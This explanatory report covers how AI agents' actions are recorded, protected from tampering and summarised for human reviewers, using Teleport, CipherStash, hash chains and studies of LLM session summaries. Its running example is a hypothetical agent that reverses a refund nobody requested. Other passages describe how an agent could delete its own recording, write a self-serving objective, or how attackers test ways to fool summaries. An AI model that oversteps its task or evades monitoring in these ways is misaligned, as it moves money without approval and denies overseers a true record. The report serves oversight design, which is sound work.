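|---|---|---|
| During the session | Teleport sends each event to its central Auth Service at once | Teleport writes events to a local disk and uploads them at the end |
| If an event can't reach the Auth Service | Teleport ends the session | the session continues, and Teleport retries the upload later |
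| Main requirement | a fast, reliable connection | enough disk space |
| Main risk | an interrupted task | loss or alteration of the recording before the upload |

Teleport recommends synchronous recording for highly regulated environments, and asynchronous recording for unreliable connections or sessions that produce many events. Agents can easily produce many events, so operators who choose synchronous recording to get a complete record may also face the most interruptions.

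An interruption can leave a task half done. Suppose the shop records database sessions synchronously, and the connection to the Auth Service fails while the support agent is looking up Dana's refunds. Teleport closes the database session, and PostgreSQL undoes any open transaction. But the agent reaches the payments API over another connection, so it could still reverse a refund based on an incomplete search. The agent could also open a new database session and repeat the query, and a reviewer would find the same step twice in the record.

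Even a synchronous recorder may miss the last action before a failure. If it forwards a query to the database before storing the event, the database may already have run the query when storage fails. Storing the event first would prevent this but would slightly delay every query.

Asynchronous recording avoids interruptions, but it keeps the only copy of the recording on a local disk until the session ends. If that disk is on the server where the agent is working, and the agent has administrative rights there, it could delete the recording of its own session. Teleport can encrypt events before writing them to disk, which keeps others from reading them and makes them harder to alter, but doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file.

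If the machine crashes partway through a session, the unfinished recording stays on its disk. After the machine restarts, a background program finds the recording and uploads it, which can take about 35 minutes. A reviewer who looks right after an outage may think a delayed recording is lost. Teleport's web interface finds recordings through the audit log, which is stored separately. If the log is unavailable, recordings can't be played and can seem to be missing even though they are safely stored.

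Numbered events make lost ones easier to spot. If a Teleport session contains events 7 and 9 but not 8, event 8 was probably lost. This works only if the reviewer knows how the product numbers its events. According to Anthropic, a Cowork session that pauses and resumes keeps its identifier but restarts its numbering. Two events in one session can then have the same number, and a drop from 40 to 1 may mean only that the user restarted the application.

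Some customers of Anthropic's developer platform can also stop recording themselves by turning off the Compliance API, and they can't later recover the activity they missed. However, the log records who turned it off and when, so a reviewer knows when the gap began and whom to ask about it.

### Details left out on purpose

A log that keeps everything collects a lot of sensitive data. A query may contain a customer's email address, and an SQL command that sets a password contains the password. Office 365 for IT Pros also reports a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them, even if Copilot had only looked at them briefly during a search.

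Some products therefore remove part of what they record. CipherStash's *Audit logging* describes a database proxy that strips the values from each query but keeps the names of tables, columns and functions. It also calculates a fingerprint, a short code that represents the structure of the query. The refunds query could appear in these forms (the fingerprint is made up for this example).

```text
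Full:         SELECT amount, created_at FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 4471
Redacted:     SELECT amount, created_at FROM refunds WHERE order_id = {REDACTED}
Fingerprint:  9c41d07be2f85a36
```

A log could also replace each value with its hash, the kind of code Docker stores for a declined request. The same input always produces the same hash, and it is impractical to find two inputs with the same hash or to calculate an input from its hash. The redacted query would then end in the hash of 4471 instead of `{REDACTED}`.

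| Reviewer's question | Full query | Redacted | Redacted, with hashed value | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which table and columns did the agent query? | yes | yes | yes | only with a list of known fingerprints |
| Did it look up order 4471? | yes | no | yes, by hashing 4471 and comparing | no |
| Did it look up 500 orders, or one order 500 times? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Has the agent run this kind of query before? | yes, after ignoring the values | yes | yes, after ignoring the hash | yes |

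Fingerprints are most useful for finding unusual behaviour. CipherStash gives `SELECT a, b FROM c` and `SELECT b, a FROM c` the same fingerprint because they request the same data. If the support agent normally produces 40 different fingerprints, a new one could alert a reviewer without exposing any customer's details. But fingerprints leave out the values in a query, which can hide important differences. For example, a query limited to 10 rows has the same fingerprint as the same query limited to a million rows.

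Hashed values are easier to uncover when there are few possible inputs. For example, if order numbers run from 1 to 10,000, anyone with the log could hash every number and see which hash matches the one in the log. A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation, so only someone with the key can make the comparison.

Redacting the query loses less information if the log keeps other details. With row identifiers, which CipherStash's proxy records, the reviewer could look up refunds 88120 and 88131 and find that both belong to order 4471. But if a search returned nothing, there would be no identifiers, and the reviewer couldn't find out what the agent had searched for.

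Redaction can also remove too little. CipherStash stores PostgreSQL's error messages unchanged, and these sometimes quote the rejected value. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* warns that error messages from its API can repeat part of the request.

If CipherStash's proxy can't parse a query, it leaves the query's whole text out of the log because it can't reliably remove every value. That protects customers, but the queries it can't parse may include the unusual ones that a reviewer would most want to read.

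Anthropic's two records of Cowork differ in what they leave out. The Compliance API transcripts mask nothing, so they can include a password that an agent reads from a file. Cowork's OpenTelemetry events leave out prompts, replies and tool inputs unless an administrator chooses to include them, but they always contain the paths of the folders a user has connected. Some older versions of the application included the text by default, so if a company's computers run different versions, one employee's log might contain full prompts while a colleague's contains none.

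### Making later changes visible

An accurate entry is of little use if someone can change it later without leaving a trace. Users can delete some records through ordinary product features. If a user deletes a chat with Claude, the Compliance API still lists the chat and the time of deletion, but not its content. If the user deletes a Cowork session that ran in the cloud, the API no longer returns the session. A company that needs those transcripts has to export them before they are deleted.

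Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow existing ones to be changed or deleted, usually for a fixed period. This protection works as long as the storage's administrators can't override it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes but doesn't prevent them.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. Each entry gets a code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code:

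$$h(i) = H\big(h(i-1) \,\|\, e(i)\big)$$

Here $e(i)$ is the text of entry $i$, $h(i)$ is its code, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins the two pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, here 0000. The chain for order 4471 could look like this, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

| $i$ | Entry $e(i)$ | Code $h(i)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:07, support-agent queries refunds for order 4471 | H(0000 ‖ entry 1) = 3fa1 |
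| 2 | 09:14:19, support-agent opens refund-worker.log | H(3fa1 ‖ entry 2) = b07c |
| 3 | 09:14:31, support-agent reverses a refund on order 4471 | H(b07c ‖ entry 3) = e592 |

If somebody deletes entry 2 to hide that the agent read the log file, a checker will calculate the code for the reversal from 3fa1 instead of b07c and get something other than e592. Changing a single character in entry 1 would change its code and break the chain from that point on.

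But a person who can edit the log can usually recalculate the codes as well. After deleting entry 2, they could recalculate the codes for the reversal and every entry after it, making the chain consistent again. To catch this, the operator has to keep a recent code somewhere the editor can't reach, such as with an outside auditor. If the auditor received e592 at 10:00, any rewritten version of these three entries would end in a different code. Entries written after 10:00 aren't protected until the auditor receives the next code.

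| What happened | Chain alone | Chain with a code stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits one entry and nothing else | detected | detected |
| Somebody edits an entry and recalculates all later codes | missed | detected, if the stored code covers the entry |
| Somebody cuts off the newest entries | missed | detected, if the stored code covers them |
| The recorder never wrote an entry | missed | missed |
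| The recorder wrote a false entry | missed | missed |

The last two rows describe the main limitation. If Microsoft had put Copilot's audit records into a hash chain in July 2025, every code would have been correct, but the file references would still have been missing. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a record since the operator stored its code, but not that the record was complete or true. To check that, a reviewer needs a second source, such as the payments service's ledger or the database's own log.

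Checking the hash chain of a long log also takes a lot of work. To show an auditor that the first of a million entries matches the latest code, the shop would have to supply all the later entries, and the auditor would have to calculate a million hashes. The auditor would also see a lot of unrelated customer data.

A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The log hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, where $L_1$ to $L_4$ are the hashes of the entries, the calculation is:

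$$A = H(L_1 \,\|\, L_2), \qquad B = H(L_3 \,\|\, L_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(A \,\|\, B)$$

To prove that the reversal is entry 3, the shop gives the auditor that entry along with $L_4$ and $A$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $L_3$, combines it with $L_4$ to get $B$, and combines $A$ with $B$ to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor saved earlier, the entry was in the log at that time and hasn't changed. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

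Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes, as in SHA-256.

This proof covers one entry and doesn't show that the others are still there. A second kind of proof, which also needs only a small number of hashes, shows that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one in the same order. The auditor can use it to confirm that the shop has only added to the log since the last visit. The shop could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor, so auditors have to compare the roots they receive.

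A duty to erase personal data can conflict with a hash chain, because removing an entry makes the check fail. The usual solution is to build the chain from hashes of the entries and store the entries separately. The shop can then delete an entry's text and keep its hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Since someone could guess a short or predictable entry from its hash, the shop should also add a random value to each entry before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

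### What an attacker could do with the proxy

A proxy that records SQL has to read decrypted traffic, and if it injects credentials, it also logs in to the database itself. An attacker who takes over the proxy could therefore read customers' data as agents request it and run queries on every system for which the proxy has a login. If one proxy serves both the refunds database and the payments API, taking it over exposes both.

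The attacker could also control what the proxy logs from then on, for example by leaving out their own queries or recording them under the name `support-agent-07`. A comparison with pgAudit's log could still reveal the missing queries.

For SSH, operators can avoid some of this risk by keeping Teleport's default of recording on the server, so that the proxy passes on only encrypted traffic and stores no secrets. If they record at the proxy instead, clients in some setups must also let the proxy use their login keys. For databases, Teleport has no software running on the database server, so its Database Service has to do the recording. Operators can still run a separate Database Service for each important database, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the rest.

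The stored recordings also need protection, since they can contain the same data as the traffic. Teleport can encrypt them, but a company that loses the keys can then lose its recordings. Teleport warns that managing the keys by hand makes mistakes that prevent recording or replay much more likely, and its cloud service doesn't allow manual key management.

Operators can limit the damage by giving the proxy fewer powers. A read-only database account would keep an attacker from changing refunds through the database, and a log that leaves out returned rows contains less to steal. The proxy needs permission to add entries to the log store, but not to change or delete them. An attacker who took over such a proxy could falsify new entries but could not alter the ones already stored.

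## How is machine activity turned into an account a person can read?

A complete, unaltered record can still be of little use to a reviewer. The shop's manager wants to know whether the support agent should have reversed a refund on order 4471, but the logs contain an SQL query, a file path, a tool call and an HTTP request, in different formats and partly under different account names. A person or program has to translate these into sentences about customers, refunds and money.

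### Why reviewers can't work from raw logs

The most obvious obstacle is volume. If a company's agents opened 1,000 sessions a day, each session produced 200 events, and a reviewer needed five seconds to read an event, reading one day's events would take about 278 hours.

$$1{,}000 \times 200 \times 5\ \text{s} = 1{,}000{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 278\ \text{hours}$$

At five seconds per event, the company would need about 35 people reading for eight hours to get through one day's events. Five seconds is enough to read a short query, but not to find out what the table in it is for.

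Kernel events are far more numerous. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual output of kernel audit logs at 5,000 to 500,000 records a minute, of which an attack accounts for a tiny part. *Automate compliance session review with Teleport and Amazon Bedrock* (Arent and Boreddy) reports that some teams employ several people full time to watch session recordings, and that organisations still don't fully analyse everything they record. Arent works for Teleport and Boreddy for Amazon Web Services (AWS), and both companies sell an automated alternative, but the volume of records supports their account.

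A log sorted by time also mixes unrelated tasks. While the support agent is looking into Dana's question, other copies of the agent may be answering other employees, and their queries and file openings appear among its own. If eight events could each belong to either of two tasks, there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign them.

Investigators of break-ins face the same difficulty. *TGCM* (Wong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 steps from an incident in which two ransomware groups, Karma and Conti, were active in the same network, probably after a third party had broken in and given them access. The groups' steps alternate, and each group probably copied data to a cloud service. An investigator who sorted the steps by type would put those two thefts together, although different groups carried them out.

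Agents' activity is also harder to review because they write new queries for each task. A nightly script runs the same SQL each time, so a reviewer soon learns to skip it. An agent asked Dana's question on two different days might write these two queries.

```sql
SELECT amount, created_at FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 4471;

SELECT r.created_at, r.amount
FROM orders o JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.id
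WHERE o.id = 4471;
```

Both queries should return the same refunds, but the second also uses the `orders` table. A program that groups queries by structure would put them in different groups, and a reviewer has to read both to find out that they do the same job.

Even a short, tidy log leaves the semantic gap between low-level events and the purpose of the work. Wong and colleagues describe a typical log event as a subject, an operation and an object. For the support agent, one such event is `python3`, "open", `refund-worker.log`. The agent would produce the same event whether it was investigating a double refund, checking whether the worker was running, or looking for customer data to steal. One purpose can also produce a single event on one day and fifty on another. Reading more events of the same kind doesn't close the gap, because none of them records the purpose.

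### Earlier work on intrusion investigation

Security researchers were working on this problem before companies had AI agents to review. They usually start with a provenance graph like the one Agent-Warden builds, in which an arrow runs from a file to a process that read it, and from that process to a file it wrote. An investigator starts at a suspicious event and follows the arrows backward to find the cause, then forward from the cause to find everything else it affected.

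The arrows often show dependencies that don't exist. Milajerdi and colleagues give the example of a browser with several tabs open, each receiving data from a different website. When the browser saves a file, the kernel's log shows one process receiving data from all the sites and then writing the file, so the file appears to depend on every site. They call this "dependency explosion". The same problem can occur with an agent's process. If the support agent had answered 40 questions in one process that morning, a backward search from the refund reversal could lead to the data it had read for all 40.

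ProPatrol deals with this by dividing a long-running process into "active execution units", each of which handles one input. In the Chrome browser, a unit is one website the user visits, and in the Thunderbird email program it is one email. To find where a unit begins, the researchers repeated an action such as opening a tab, recorded the program's requests to the kernel each time, and looked for the longest sequence of requests that occurred in every recording, even if other requests came in between. A simplified, invented example follows.

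```text
Recording 1:  socket, read, connect, write, send
Recording 2:  socket, connect, open, send
Recording 3:  read, socket, connect, write, send

In all three: socket, connect, send
```

ProPatrol starts a new unit whenever this sequence appears in the log. It assigns the requests that follow to that unit until another such sequence indicates that the user has switched to a different website. A backward search can then stop at the website responsible instead of continuing to all the others.

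Milajerdi and colleagues tested ProPatrol on five attack scenarios involving browsers, email and chat programs. It identified the right unit in each and slowed the computer by less than 2% on average. The method needs no changes to the programs it monitors, but it works only for programs that already keep their inputs apart. It also relies on a user action, such as opening an email, to start each unit.

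WATSON (2021) infers what an event means from the contexts in which it occurs, combines connected events into behaviours, and clusters similar behaviours so that an analyst can examine one example from each cluster. DepComm (2022) instead divides a provenance graph into groups of processes that work together, such as those that compress a file, and summarises each group by the main paths information takes through it.

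Many systems also replace groups of events with names from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Wong and colleagues describe how this reduces an attack to a short sequence, such as a malicious email attachment, a command, the theft of passwords, and the removal of data, but they warn that the translation is often noisy and incomplete. Because the catalogue describes attacks, it also has no technique that fits an agent's mistakes in the shop's ordinary business well, such as reversing a refund that nobody asked it to reverse.

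ProPatrol has to infer where one task ends and the next begins, but an agent's software can mark the boundary for reviewers by writing a trace identifier into its records. Where the identifier is missing, as it probably is in the database log, reviewers have to infer the boundary too.

### From eight events to a short account

The following log for order 4471 combines entries from five recorders. The values are invented, and the real entries would be longer.

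| No. | Time | Recorder | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | agent's software | Dana's prompt: "Why did we refund order 4471 twice?" (trace `7d3e91c0`) |
| 2 | 09:14:07 | database proxy | `support-agent` runs `SELECT amount, created_at FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 4471`; 2 rows |
| 3 | 09:14:19 | refund worker's server | `support-agent` starts `python3 find_order.py 4471` |
| 4 | 09:14:19 | refund worker's server | `python3` opens `/var/log/refund-worker.log` |
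| 5 | 09:14:20 | refund worker's server | `python3` opens `/var/log/refund-worker.log` |
| 6 | 09:14:31 | MCP proxy | `support-agent-07`, on behalf of Dana, calls `reverse_refund` for order 4471, reason "duplicate refund"; no error (trace `7d3e91c0`) |
| 7 | 09:14:31 | payments proxy | `POST /v1/refunds/88131/reversals`, €39.00; success (trace `7d3e91c0`) |
| 8 | 09:14:36 | agent's software | final message: "The refund worker timed out and issued the refund again. I have corrected the duplicate." (trace `7d3e91c0`) |

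The recorders use different names for the same things, so a program first has to convert their entries to a common format, a step called normalisation. Elastic's *Teleport Audit Events Integration* does this for Teleport's log by labelling every event with a standard kind, category, type and outcome. An error at this step affects everything that follows. For example, a converter that took the outcome of an MCP call from its HTTP status would record a refused reversal as completed.

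The program joins events 1, 6, 7 and 8 by their trace identifier. Events 2 to 5 have none. Session identifiers connect the three events on the server to each other, but not to the query or to Dana's question. To make those connections, the program has to use the times, the account and the order number, which appears in both the query and the Python script's arguments. This is good evidence but not proof, since several copies of the agent might share the account `support-agent`. The program should record how it made each connection, so that a reviewer can tell a guess based on time from a matching identifier. AgentSight, which links a model's replies to system events on one machine, could add more evidence if it ran on the same machine as the agent.

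**Repeated events can be merged.** Events 4 and 5 can become one line, "opened the refund worker's log twice". The line should keep the count, the first and last times, the number of failures, and the differences between events that look alike. If an agent ran one query with 500 different order numbers, a reviewer needs to know that it looked up 500 orders, not just that it queried the refunds table 500 times.

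Events 6 and 7 record one action at two places, so a program that counted them separately would report two reversals instead of one.

**Events can be grouped into steps.** A script may produce hundreds of events, but they usually serve one step of the task. The tool call is a natural unit for an agent, since everything between the call and its result probably belongs to it. Here the steps are looking up the refunds, searching the log, reversing a refund, and answering Dana.

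The manager may not know what `refunds_reader` or `refund-worker-1` is, so the shop can maintain a list that translates these into "the account for looking up refunds" and "the server that issues refunds". The written account should keep the original names next to the translations, because names change and such lists go out of date. Some translations also need information from outside the log. Event 7, for example, identifies a refund by the number 88131 but doesn't give its date, which somebody would have to look up in the database.

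The account should describe each action's effect, because a reviewer mainly needs to know whether the action read something, changed something, or sent something elsewhere. The form of a request doesn't reliably show this. Every MCP tool call is a POST, whether it reads or changes data, and an SQL query that starts with SELECT can call a function that deletes rows. The shop therefore has to record in advance what each tool does. It would label `reverse_refund` "moves money", which should put the reversal at the top of the account even though it happened near the end.

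The account should state the agent's task by quoting Dana's question. One way to capture the question is with Teleport's proxy, which sits between the agent and its model and writes every request and response to the audit log. Teleport (2026) announced the proxy in June as part of a public beta.

If nobody recorded the prompt, the account should list the task as unknown. A program might infer from events 2 to 7 alone that the task was to correct a duplicate refund, and every action would then fit that task. An account written this way can't show that an agent exceeded its instructions, because the program derived the instructions from what the agent did.

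**Linking each sentence to its events** lets the reviewer check any sentence without searching the log. It also lets a program confirm that every event number in the account exists in the log, and that every event labeled "moves money" appears in at least one sentence.

These steps could produce the account below. In it, "observed" means a recorder captured the event, "inferred" means a person or program concluded it from the events, and "reported by the agent" means the statement is based on text the model wrote.

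| Statement | Basis | Events |
|---|---|---|
| The payments service accepted a request to reverse refund 88131, worth €39.00, on order 4471. | observed | 6, 7 |
| The request came from a tool call by `support-agent-07`, which used authority from Dana's account. | observed | 6, 7 |
| Dana had asked, "Why did we refund order 4471 twice?" | observed | 1 |
| She hadn't asked for a reversal, and nobody had approved one. | inferred | 1; no approval on record |
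| Before the reversal, a support agent found two refunds on the order and opened the refund worker's log twice. | observed | 2–5 |
| It did so to answer Dana's question. | inferred | 1–5 |
| One of the refunds was a duplicate, which the refund worker had issued after a timeout. | reported by the agent | 6, 8 |

The manager can see from the first four rows that the agent moved money when somebody had only asked a question. The fourth row is an inference because the log might be incomplete. Dana could have asked for the reversal in an earlier conversation or approved it on a screen that nobody recorded.

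The last row matters if the manager wants to know whether the reversal was at least correct. Two refunds on one order can both be legitimate, such as when the customer returned two items. The MCP proxy recorded the words "duplicate refund" only because the model had put them in the tool call, and a proxy's record of a claim is good evidence only that the agent made it. To check whether the refund was a duplicate, the manager would need the lines of the refund worker's log that the agent read, and none of the eight events contains them.

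### Templates and language models

A program can turn logged events into readable text by filling in a fixed template, which is a sentence with gaps for an event's values, or by asking a language model to summarize the events.

A template for the reversal could be "{actor} reversed refund {number} ({amount}) for {user}". The same event always produces the same sentence, and the template can't add a refund that isn't in the log. But the wording can still mislead, since "`support-agent-07` reversed refund 88131 (€39.00) for Dana" sounds as if Dana asked for the reversal. Once somebody notices this, they can change "for {user}" to "with authority from {user}", which corrects the wording for every future reversal.

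Templates work best for a fixed set of tools, since somebody has to write a sentence for each tool. They don't work well for SQL and scripts that an agent writes for a particular task. A template can report that the agent ran `find_order.py`, but a program would have to interpret the script's code to explain what it did. Templates also produce one sentence per event or group of events, so a long session would still produce a long account.

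A language model can read an unfamiliar script, identify that ten differently worded queries had the same aim, and summarise an hour's work in a paragraph. It can also leave out the one event that mattered, connect two unrelated events, or state the agent's explanation as fact. The wording may change from one run to the next, so correcting one bad summary doesn't ensure the next will be right.

An operator can combine templates with model-written descriptions. For the support agent, templates could describe every action that moves money or changes data, while a model describes the searching and reading in between. The reversal would then appear in the account whether or not the model would have included it. The shop would still have to keep its list of important tools up to date, because the model would describe the actions of any new tool that lacked a template.

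### How Teleport summarises sessions

Teleport's product uses a language model to summarize session recordings. According to Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries*, customers have to turn the feature on, and it covers interactive SSH sessions, interactive sessions on Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), and database sessions. Teleport extended it to recordings of Windows desktops in July 2026 and Linux desktops in November.

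When a session ends, Teleport compares it with a list of policies. Each policy specifies the kinds of session it applies to and the language model that should summarise them. It can also include a filter that selects, for instance, only production systems, certain users, or a particular database. Teleport checks the policies in alphabetical order by name and uses only the first that matches, so it never summarises a session twice.

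The order can have unintended results. Suppose the shop has a general policy called `all-sessions` and a second one called `prod-databases`, which sends sessions on important databases to a more capable model. Teleport would check `all-sessions` first, so the second policy would never take effect. The shop could fix this by renaming the general policy to `z-all-sessions`.

If a policy matches, Teleport sends the recording to the model, which may run at OpenAI, on Amazon Bedrock, or on the customer's own machines. The summary usually appears within a minute after the recording is uploaded. Anyone with access to a recording can also read its summary, and Teleport lets users search summaries with queries in ordinary language.

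The model also rates the session's risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to Arent and Boreddy, the rating depends on the commands, signs that somebody disguised or encoded them, and departures from expected behaviour. The rating is not an independent check on the summary, because the same request to the model produces both, and a model that misunderstands a session will probably get both wrong.

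Teleport writes the result to the audit log as an event. The fields below are Teleport's, but the values are invented.

```json
{
  "event": "session.summarized",
  "session_type": "ssh",
  "username": "deploy-agent",
  "model_name": "shop-summaries",
  "risk_level": "CRITICAL",
  "short_description": "Copied a password file to an outside server and deleted the command history",
  "sid": "e07b52c4-3f18-4a6d-9c21-5d8a6b90f3e2"
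}
```

A company can forward this event to its security-monitoring software and have critical sessions trigger an alert. A reviewer can use the session identifier, `sid`, to find the recording, but the short description doesn't identify the commands that copied the file. To find those, the reviewer needs the timeline, added in Teleport 18.7, which lists what happened in the session in chronological order and lets the reviewer jump to particular moments in the recording. Since May 2026, the timeline has also marked suspicious commands and given the identifiers of any ATT&CK techniques it detects. The timeline comes close to linking each statement to its events, but the reviewer reaches the recording from a moment in the timeline, not from each sentence of the summary.

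Accounts differ on what the ratings are for. Arent and Boreddy write that the ratings order sessions for human review and don't drive automated decisions. Teleport's product page advertises automatic action based on a risk's severity, and events that can trigger a lock on a user or agent. A wrong rating does little harm if it only moves a session down a reviewer's list, but if it locks the support agent's account, the agent stops answering everybody's questions until someone intervenes.

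Long sessions get no summary. By default, Teleport doesn't send a recording to the model if it is larger than 200 kB. Teleport found that each token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, takes up between two and four bytes of a recording, so the limit is equivalent to

$$\frac{200{,}000}{4} = 50{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{200{,}000}{2} = 100{,}000 \ \text{tokens.}$$

An administrator can change the limit, but the summary still fails if the recording is longer than the model can accept, and OpenAI charges the customer for the rejected text. Teleport doesn't split long recordings into parts and summarise each one.

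An agent could reach 200 kB in roughly ten minutes at the rate HashiCorp gives for its own product, about 20 KB per minute of simple shell activity, though the two companies' formats may differ. If the support agent had printed the whole refund log to the terminal instead of searching it with a script, that one command might have produced 200 kB. The sessions without summaries are therefore the longest ones, which take a person the most time to review.

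A reviewer can't request a summary later, because Teleport creates summaries only when a session ends. It also can't redo a summary with a better model. If the shop discovers that it had no policy for its refunds database last month, somebody has to review that month's recordings by other means. Changing the policies can also stop future summaries without affecting the recordings. Since November, Teleport has required administrators to confirm such changes with multi-factor authentication.

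For order 4471, these summaries would cover only part of what happened. The database session could have one, and so could the session on the refund worker's server if the agent opened an interactive shell there instead of just sending a single command. The reversal would have no summary, because the documented session types don't include MCP or other API traffic. Each summary also covers only one session, and neither recording contains Dana's question. A reviewer might read two accurate summaries of harmless lookups, both rated low risk, and not learn that money had moved.

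Teleport warns that the summaries' accuracy may vary. When it introduced them in 2025, it claimed that early customers had cut their review time by more than 90%. The company's figure measures time saved, not how many problems reviewers found.

### Summaries made for agents

On 21 July, Teleport (2026) announced three additions that would fill several of these gaps. They build on Beams, which Teleport's *Beams* describes as short-lived, isolated virtual machines for running agents, each with its own identity. Beams Session Summaries are meant to combine an agent's identity, privileges, tool calls and API calls with its prompts, the model's responses and its written reasoning. Agentic Classifiers would let a company write rules in ordinary language and flag behaviour that doesn't fit an agent's declared objective. Risk Scoring covers SSH, Kubernetes and database sessions, much as the existing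 ratings do.

Such a summary could in principle include both Dana's question and the reversal. Whether it would flag the reversal depends on what counts as the declared objective. Moving money clearly goes beyond answering her question, but it fits a general description of the agent's job, such as "resolve refund problems". A company would therefore have to record an objective for each task, and a person or another program would have to write it, because the agent could write one that suits its own actions.

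Teleport promotes the summaries as a way to see what an agent "was thinking", though they would contain only the text the model produced.

Teleport planned to preview the three additions at the Black Hat security conference from 4 to 6 August and to give customers hands-on access "this fall". It has since declared Beams itself generally available, but it is unclear whether the summaries are too. The release notes up to version 19.0.1, dated 23 November 2026, mention neither Beams Session Summaries nor Agentic Classifiers. The closest entry, from 10 November, describes a new ability to replay audit events from Beams, including captured traffic. Teleport could have released the summaries separately from its numbered versions, so they may be available even though the notes don't mention them. A company that wants to rely on them should ask Teleport whether they are still in preview.

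## How reliable are these accounts, and what can reviewers do with them?

The shop's manager may have only a short summary, such as "the agent corrected a duplicate refund on order 4471". Before paying the customer again or restricting the agent, the manager needs to know how often such summaries are wrong. Companies and researchers have published only a few tests, and most measure something narrower, such as whether a model found the traces of a staged attack.

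### Tests of session summaries

*Using LLMs to summarize user sessions*, by Joshi, Sodhi and Chang, describes an early experiment at Elastic with GPT-4. A security researcher wrote summaries of ten Linux sessions without seeing the model's versions. Three evaluators then compared the two sets, looking for missing facts, invented details and inconsistent formats. They rated eight of the ten model summaries good by majority vote. With so few sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 49% to 94%.

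The failed summaries lacked important facts because of how the team had prepared the input. Some sessions had hundreds of thousands of events, far more than the model could accept, so the team condensed each session into counts and lists of the 20 most frequent values. Such lists drop rare events, which are often the ones a reviewer wants. If the support agent had used 25 tools in a session and called `reverse_refund` only once, the model's input could have omitted the reversal.

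GPT-4 was usually right about plain facts such as user names and network ports, but occasionally invented details when describing what the user was trying to do. Joshi and colleagues also found that scores from standard formulas for rating summaries automatically didn't match the evaluators' preferences. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the 80% figure is mainly of historical interest, but even they can't report facts that somebody removed from their input.

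Teleport hired a firm, Persistence Security, to try to fool its summaries. According to Teleport's *Turn Session Recordings into Security Intelligence*, the firm ran more than 150 attack sessions and found that current models resisted most common evasion techniques. The attacks that worked still left signs, since a failed or rejected summary can trigger an alert.

Teleport paid for this test, and its published account doesn't give the share of attacks the models caught or the share of harmless sessions they rated as risky. The test also involved deliberate attackers, whereas the shop's agent hid nothing, so a summary of its work would depend on whether the model recognised that an ordinary-looking action hadn't been requested.

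### Reconstructing an attack from system events

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) give more detailed results for break-ins in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*. Their system, ANCHOR, selects suspicious activity from a provenance graph and has a language model write an account of the attack. They tested it on six sets of logs from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which security experts attacked test machines while scripts imitated ordinary work.

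For each exercise, the researchers had a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces of the attack such as a malicious file or an outside address. They counted how many indicators ANCHOR's account included, and how many of those it assigned to the right stage of the attack, such as the initial break-in or the theft of data. The table sums the counts from the two exercises for each operating system.

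| Operating system | Indicators in the account | Indicators in the right stage |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 27 of 31 (87%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Linux | 17 of 21 (81%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Android | 10 of 32 (31%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |

On FreeBSD and Linux, ANCHOR's account would give a reviewer a good list of things to examine, but the reviewer would have to work out what many of them were for. On Android, the account would omit most of the evidence, which the researchers attribute partly to short-lived app files and to having little normal activity for comparison.

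ANCHOR compares each event with a record of normal activity on the machines it watches. An earlier system, OCR-APT, had no such record, and its published reports described `vmstat`, a routine tool for displaying memory use, as attacker reconnaissance and a scheduled backup job as an attempt to gain and keep control of the machine. In one FreeBSD exercise, ANCHOR found 14 of 16 indicators with its records of normal activity and its running notes on the case, but only 7 without them. It also found 14 when the researchers replaced its usual model with the older GPT-4o-mini, so the added context mattered more than the choice of model in that exercise.

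Records of normal activity may be less helpful for AI agents, which often create new files. If the model rates an event as suspicious and one of the files or programs involved has no record of normal activity, ANCHOR raises the rating to "highly suspicious" without running the model again. The support agent's `find_order.py` would have no such record if the agent had just written it.

The two scores also don't count harmless events that an account wrongly presents as part of an attack, and a reviewer would spend time on each of these. Zheng and colleagues put the cost of investigating one day of logs at $0.67 in one exercise and $1.31 in another, but these figures cover only the model, so the whole review could still be expensive.

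### Locating errors in an agent's trace

Other studies have models look for an agent's mistakes. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) tested whether models could find the step where an agent went wrong. The test used 281 known errors from *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of annotated agent traces (ordered records of an agent's steps).

| Who looked for the errors | Errors located |
|---|---|
| One model with the trace | 87 of 281 (31%) |
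| One model with the trace and a description of how the agent was built | 138 of 281 (49%) |
| A set of model judges, each checking one aspect of the agent's work | 241 of 281 (86%) |

The description of the agent barely helped the model detect more errors, but it made the model much better at identifying the right step. This suggests that the shop could make a simple improvement by telling its summarising model what each of the agent's tools does.

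The set of judges worked best, but it is the paper's own method, and the 86% doesn't show how many correct steps the judges flagged. The judge that checked whether an agent had followed its plan found most of the relevant errors but raised many false alarms. The paper recommends it when a person will look at every flag.

Agreement between two automatic checkers can also make them look more reliable than they are. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge with a rule-based check on 1,917 traces, to see whether the agents' answers had support in what their tools had returned. The two agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule only 20.9%. Two checkers that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree almost as often, because both would reject most answers:

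$$p_e = (0.064 \times 0.209) + (0.936 \times 0.791) \approx 0.754$$

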